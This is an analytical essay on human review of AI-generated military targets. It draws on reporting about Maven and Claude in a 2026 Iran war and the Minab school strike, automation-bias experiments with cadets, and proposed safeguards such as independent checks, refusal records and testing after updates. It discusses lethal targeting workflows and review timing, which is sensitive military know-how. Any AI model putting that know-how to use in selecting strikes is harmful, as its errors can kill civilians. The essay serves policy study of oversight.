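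If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may have been less hurried than +972's article suggested, but they could still have approved many wrong names while following their rules carefully. Slowing them down would not help much if a 90 percent chance was good enough under the rules. Neither account includes published records of how long reviewers spent or how many names they rejected.

### Maven and the school in Minab

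The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit that used Maven before 2026 and, with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, Maven also worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify "points of interest". Sources told the CNN reporter Lyngaas that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders, and a busy officer may not see much difference between a point of interest and a potential target.

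The war began on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Just Security says was ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

An attack on the first morning hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Airwars (2026), it killed at least 157 people, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base.

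The best-supported explanation for the strike on the girls' school in Minab is old intelligence. In March, two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data might be to blame (reported in The Times of Israel, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data*, 2026). Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary military finding of a "targeting error", and Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) analysed the strike as an intelligence failure. Three sources later told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike (reported in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

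Звезда, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, is a weaker source. Its *Bloomberg* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a Pentagon analyst had noted changes at the site, but in a digital tool that nobody had linked to the official database. If so, someone had noticed the error, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

AI's role is less clear. The New York Times reported in March that investigators looked into whether AI models or other software were at fault. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports their finding that old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts, and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Its headline overstates the findings, since AI was only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that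 Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These reports are consistent with a simple sequence in which an old record described the school as part of the military site, the software put that record on a list of proposed targets, and nobody looked at the building again. On that account, the software quickly passed on a human error rather than mistaking children for soldiers, and people trusted the result too much. But the evidence for AI's part comes from unnamed officials, and the review that could confirm it remains unpublished. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. That may well be true, but it does not show what that person checked.

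A congressional hearing on 16 September dealt with military AI in general and added no finding about what happened in Minab either. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from universities, think tanks and human rights groups, and no Pentagon officials. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. This is a plausible argument about systems like Maven.

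EconoTimes also reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Whether any individual committed one would depend largely on what that person knew, including about the warnings.

### Cadets, civilians and unknown aircraft

Wars provide dramatic cases but no count of the mistakes that reviewers caught. Experiments can provide one, because the researchers know the right answers.

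Horowitz and Kahn ran the first of two linked experiments in 2022 and published it in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

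In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only ten or seven seconds and an unclear view of the aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, then received advice and could change their mind. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right about half the time regardless of the description.

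Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent.

These percentages understate how often people accepted bad advice. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, good or bad. Since only about half of that advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice roughly 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. A regression in the paper that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task gives nearly the same figures, 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

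That adjustment matters because the two groups differed greatly in skill. In practice the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft and the public 52 percent, which is barely better than chance, so the public had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they attribute to distrust of algorithms. The figure is hard to interpret. For cadets, it means 229 rejections in only about 258 rounds where the AI was right. Since most cadets could do the task, in many of those 229 cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

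The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than whether it was a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army with honest test reports. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. A supplier's reassuring label might affect an officer in the same way.

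### From the survey to the war room

Misidentifying an aircraft in this survey had no consequences for the participant or anyone else. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit for about 12 minutes' work. They were not exhausted, under pressure from a commander, or grieving friends killed by the people on the target list. Stress might make officers more careful than the cadets or more willing to accept an answer, but the survey cannot show which.

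The aircraft task also had a correct answer that participants could see on the screen. A reviewer checking whether a man belongs to an armed group has no picture guide to compare him with. Proportionality judgments may have no single correct answer.

Ten rounds are also too few for complacency to develop. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row may therefore be less alert when reviewing the next. The survey also tested only whether people accept bad advice. It could not test whether a lack of warning from the software leads people to overlook something, such as a school next to a base.

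The study cannot show that military training caused the cadets' better results, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar, and 72 percent of them were men, against 43 percent of the public. Cadets also lack the habits, good or bad, that officers form over years.

In practice, as in surveys, people do not always defer to software. Risk scores had little effect on how often American judges detained defendants. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, with very little time to decide, rejected output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

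### Approving is not the same as deciding

Participants in both experiments had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first, and then looks for errors in it instead of working out independently what a building is.

Suppose the file on a building contains a database entry that reads "military storage", a satellite image and a score of 0.93. An officer can take 20 seconds to check that the entry, the image and the coordinates match, and then approve the recommendation. The officer would have made no mistake in the checking, but the items match because the software put the file together from that entry. To reach an independent judgement, the officer would have to find out what people use the building for now. That would mean checking the date of the image and, if it was taken six years ago, asking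 for a new one, which might show a playground.

Deeks's lawyer has the same difficulty, since reading a file twice as carefully won't reveal a clinic that the file leaves out.

Officers also have an incentive to approve targets because approval takes less effort than refusal. On many screens an officer could approve a target with one click, but would have to explain a refusal to a superior who wants more targets. To reverse this, the officer could type what the building is, and why it is a lawful target today, before the system displays its answer. This takes a minute or two and produces a record that a court or an inquiry can later examine.

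### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need evidence that did not come from the score. In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule is useful, but it would still allow a mistake like the one at Minab. The old intelligence that reportedly caused that strike was not itself AI, so an officer who "verified" the school against the same database would have complied. The second source needs to be recent and must not share the first one's mistakes.

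For the same reason, the second source could be another machine. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program could catch many errors like the one in Minab if it compared every entry in the target database with this month's satellite images and held back any that did not match, but it would catch none if it only reread the old entries.

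A reviewer also needs time. The table shows what different review times would mean for an army that wants to review 1,000 targets within 24 hours, if each officer works a 12-hour shift.

| Time per target | Targets per officer per hour | Officer-hours for 1,000 targets | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 250 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 2,000 | 167 |

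In fifteen minutes, an officer can read a file, check the dates, look at a recent image and ask one question, but cannot gather new intelligence. At that pace, about 21 officers could have reviewed all of the first day's targets in Iran, which is not many for the world's richest armed forces. Even at two hours per target, the review would have required far fewer people than the 2,000-person cell in Iraq. A shortage of surveillance aircraft, or of analysts who know the area, could be a more serious obstacle than a shortage of reviewers.

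Having more time does not guarantee that reviewers will make a good decision. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul followed a man's car for about eight hours before a drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Just Security recounts that the man was an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into the car. The operators had spent the day interpreting what they saw to fit a suspicion they already had. A colleague assigned only to argue that he was harmless might have helped more than another eight hours of video.

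Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and refusing must not harm their careers. If CNN's sources are right, people inside the American system warned about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and their superiors went ahead anyway. An army could let any reviewer hold a planned strike until someone answers a specific question, such as "Who uses this building now?" A commander could overrule the hold, but only in writing and under their own name.

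Reviewing officers also need to know how often the system is wrong. An officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong will read them differently from one who has only heard that the system is "highly accurate". The error rate needs to be local and broken down by type of target, because an average over aircraft on runways and workshops in residential streets would mislead anyone reviewing workshops. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders, who must combine a great deal of information quickly, need to understand what such systems can and cannot do.

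### How an army would know that review works

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and the reviewers refuse 12. Even if all 12 refusals were correct, the reviewers caught only 12 percent of the errors. Without a record of refusals, no one could calculate this limit, and the army could truthfully describe the same process as "every target approved by a human".

Reviewers can be careful and still refuse few recommendations. If only 15 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, refusing 12 of them would be impressive. To find out how careful its reviewers are, an army could mix in test files whose answers it already knew, such as a school still labeled as a military site, and count how many errors they caught. Airports do something similar when software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The test files must never be able to reach a weapon.

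Outsiders have little of this information. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a human had verified it. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and that he was not looking for that kind of detail.

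An army must also find out what its strikes hit and tell the reviewers. It needs to do this quickly because the same faulty record or software may already have produced other targets. An official told the Associated Press that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. More than 120 days later there was still no final public account, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An investigation of individual blame may take that long, but searching the rest of the target list for records as old as the faulty one should take hours.

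### Testing before use, and again after updates

Reviewers cannot discover a system's error rate while they are deciding on targets. Someone has to measure it beforehand, most obviously during a legal review before the system is fielded. But lawyers dispute whether Article 36 covers advisory software, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems lack scrutiny because they are wrongly presumed to leave human judgement intact.

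The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". An army can run the tests without waiting for a legislature or for agreement about Article 36.

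Those tests should include the people. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 percent of its proposals and reviewers catch half of those mistakes, leaving 5 percent. An update reduces the software's errors to 6 percent. But the reviewers, who have come to trust it, now catch only a tenth, so 5.4 percent of the proposals are wrong after review. The software has improved and the results have got slightly worse. (The numbers are invented, but Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate systems makes the pattern plausible.)

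An update can also change which mistakes the system makes. Officers who have learned that the old version confused greenhouses with workshops will keep checking greenhouses, even if the new version confuses bakeries with workshops instead. A short retest on local examples, with the officers who will use the system, would reveal this before the first strike, and the same retest is needed when the system is moved to another city.

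### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. So the evidence on most safeguards comes from other fields, a few disasters, or reasoning alone.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Making people check independently and think critically about the advice | The best-supported design measure, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, mostly from outside the military |
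| Training in AI and decision-making | Cadets did better than the public, but training may not be the reason |
| Telling reviewers how well testers know the system | It changed cadets' behaviour, whether or not the advice was right |
| Having the software explain itself | Mixed: explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust |
| Rechecking old intelligence | No experiment, but the reporting on Minab strongly supports it |
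| More time per target | Necessary for any real check, but Kabul shows that it is not sufficient |
| Power to refuse, records of refusals and follow-up | No trials in targeting; without them nobody can tell whether review works |

Governments have mostly chosen training. A declaration on responsible military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training is worth having, but the evidence for it is moderate. The safeguard with the best evidence is making the officer check independently, and an army that relies on training alone leaves it out.

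The American bill has a similar weakness. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says its sponsors want commanders and operators to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Axios quotes wording that would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal strikes, and an approval given in twenty seconds would satisfy that. The requirement to check targets against another source would do more good.

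### Is there time for any of this?

The usual objection is that a modern war will move too fast for lengthy reviews, so an army that spends 15 minutes on each decision will lose to one that spends two seconds, and the safeguard won't protect anyone if it causes a defeat.

For missile defence this is largely right. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 45 kilometres in 50 seconds. No officer can complete a legal review in that time, and a hurried one may make matters worse, as it did aboard the Vincennes. But the task is unusually narrow. The defender is looking for fast objects heading towards a ship or a base, and an incoming missile has nobody on board. The main danger is shooting down an aircraft. People can deal with much of that danger beforehand by deciding where and when the system may fire by itself and by keeping it away from civilian air routes. While it is running,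 they can watch for friendly aircraft and switch it off if necessary.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy in military systems has a serious case behind it, including its speed. But it warns against extending autonomous targeting from constrained air defence to cities and ground operations, because trained software behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike those it learned from. Success in shooting down missiles over the sea is very weak evidence of how well a system would find workshops under people's flats.

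More reviewers can't give an army more time to respond to an incoming missile, but they can help it check planned strikes on buildings. The school in Minab could not move, and American commanders knew when their own campaign would start. They were short of capacity to check a long list of targets, and an army can add capacity by having more reviewers work at the same time, for example by dividing 1,000 files among 21 people. A strike on a fixed target that has been there for years can also nearly always be delayed by another quarter of an hour.

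David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who criticised the zero-casualty standard, doubts that careful procedures from past campaigns would survive a war with China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports his view that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful at the pace and scale of such a war. The Pentagon had insisted in its civilian-protection plan that the plan's methods would work in both kinds of war. Scale alone does not prove Deptula right, because reviewing 10,000 targets a day at 15 minutes each would take 209 officers on 12-hour shifts, who could come from the staff that the software has made unnecessary elsewhere. His stronger objection is that surveillance aircraft might not survive over China and radio links might fail, which would leave reviewers without recent evidence, a problem that faster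 approval would not solve.

Many targets allow more time for review than an incoming missile but less than a building. A rocket launcher may stop for six minutes, fire and drive away, so a fifteen-minute review would let it escape, perhaps to kill people in the next town. An army can do part of the review in advance by confirming that the enemy uses this type of launcher, mapping the homes and schools nearby, and deciding which weapons it may use on which roads. An officer then only has to check that the target really is a launcher and see who is next to it. Two minutes may be enough if a live camera is pointing at the road. If not, the officer needs to be free to let the launcher go.
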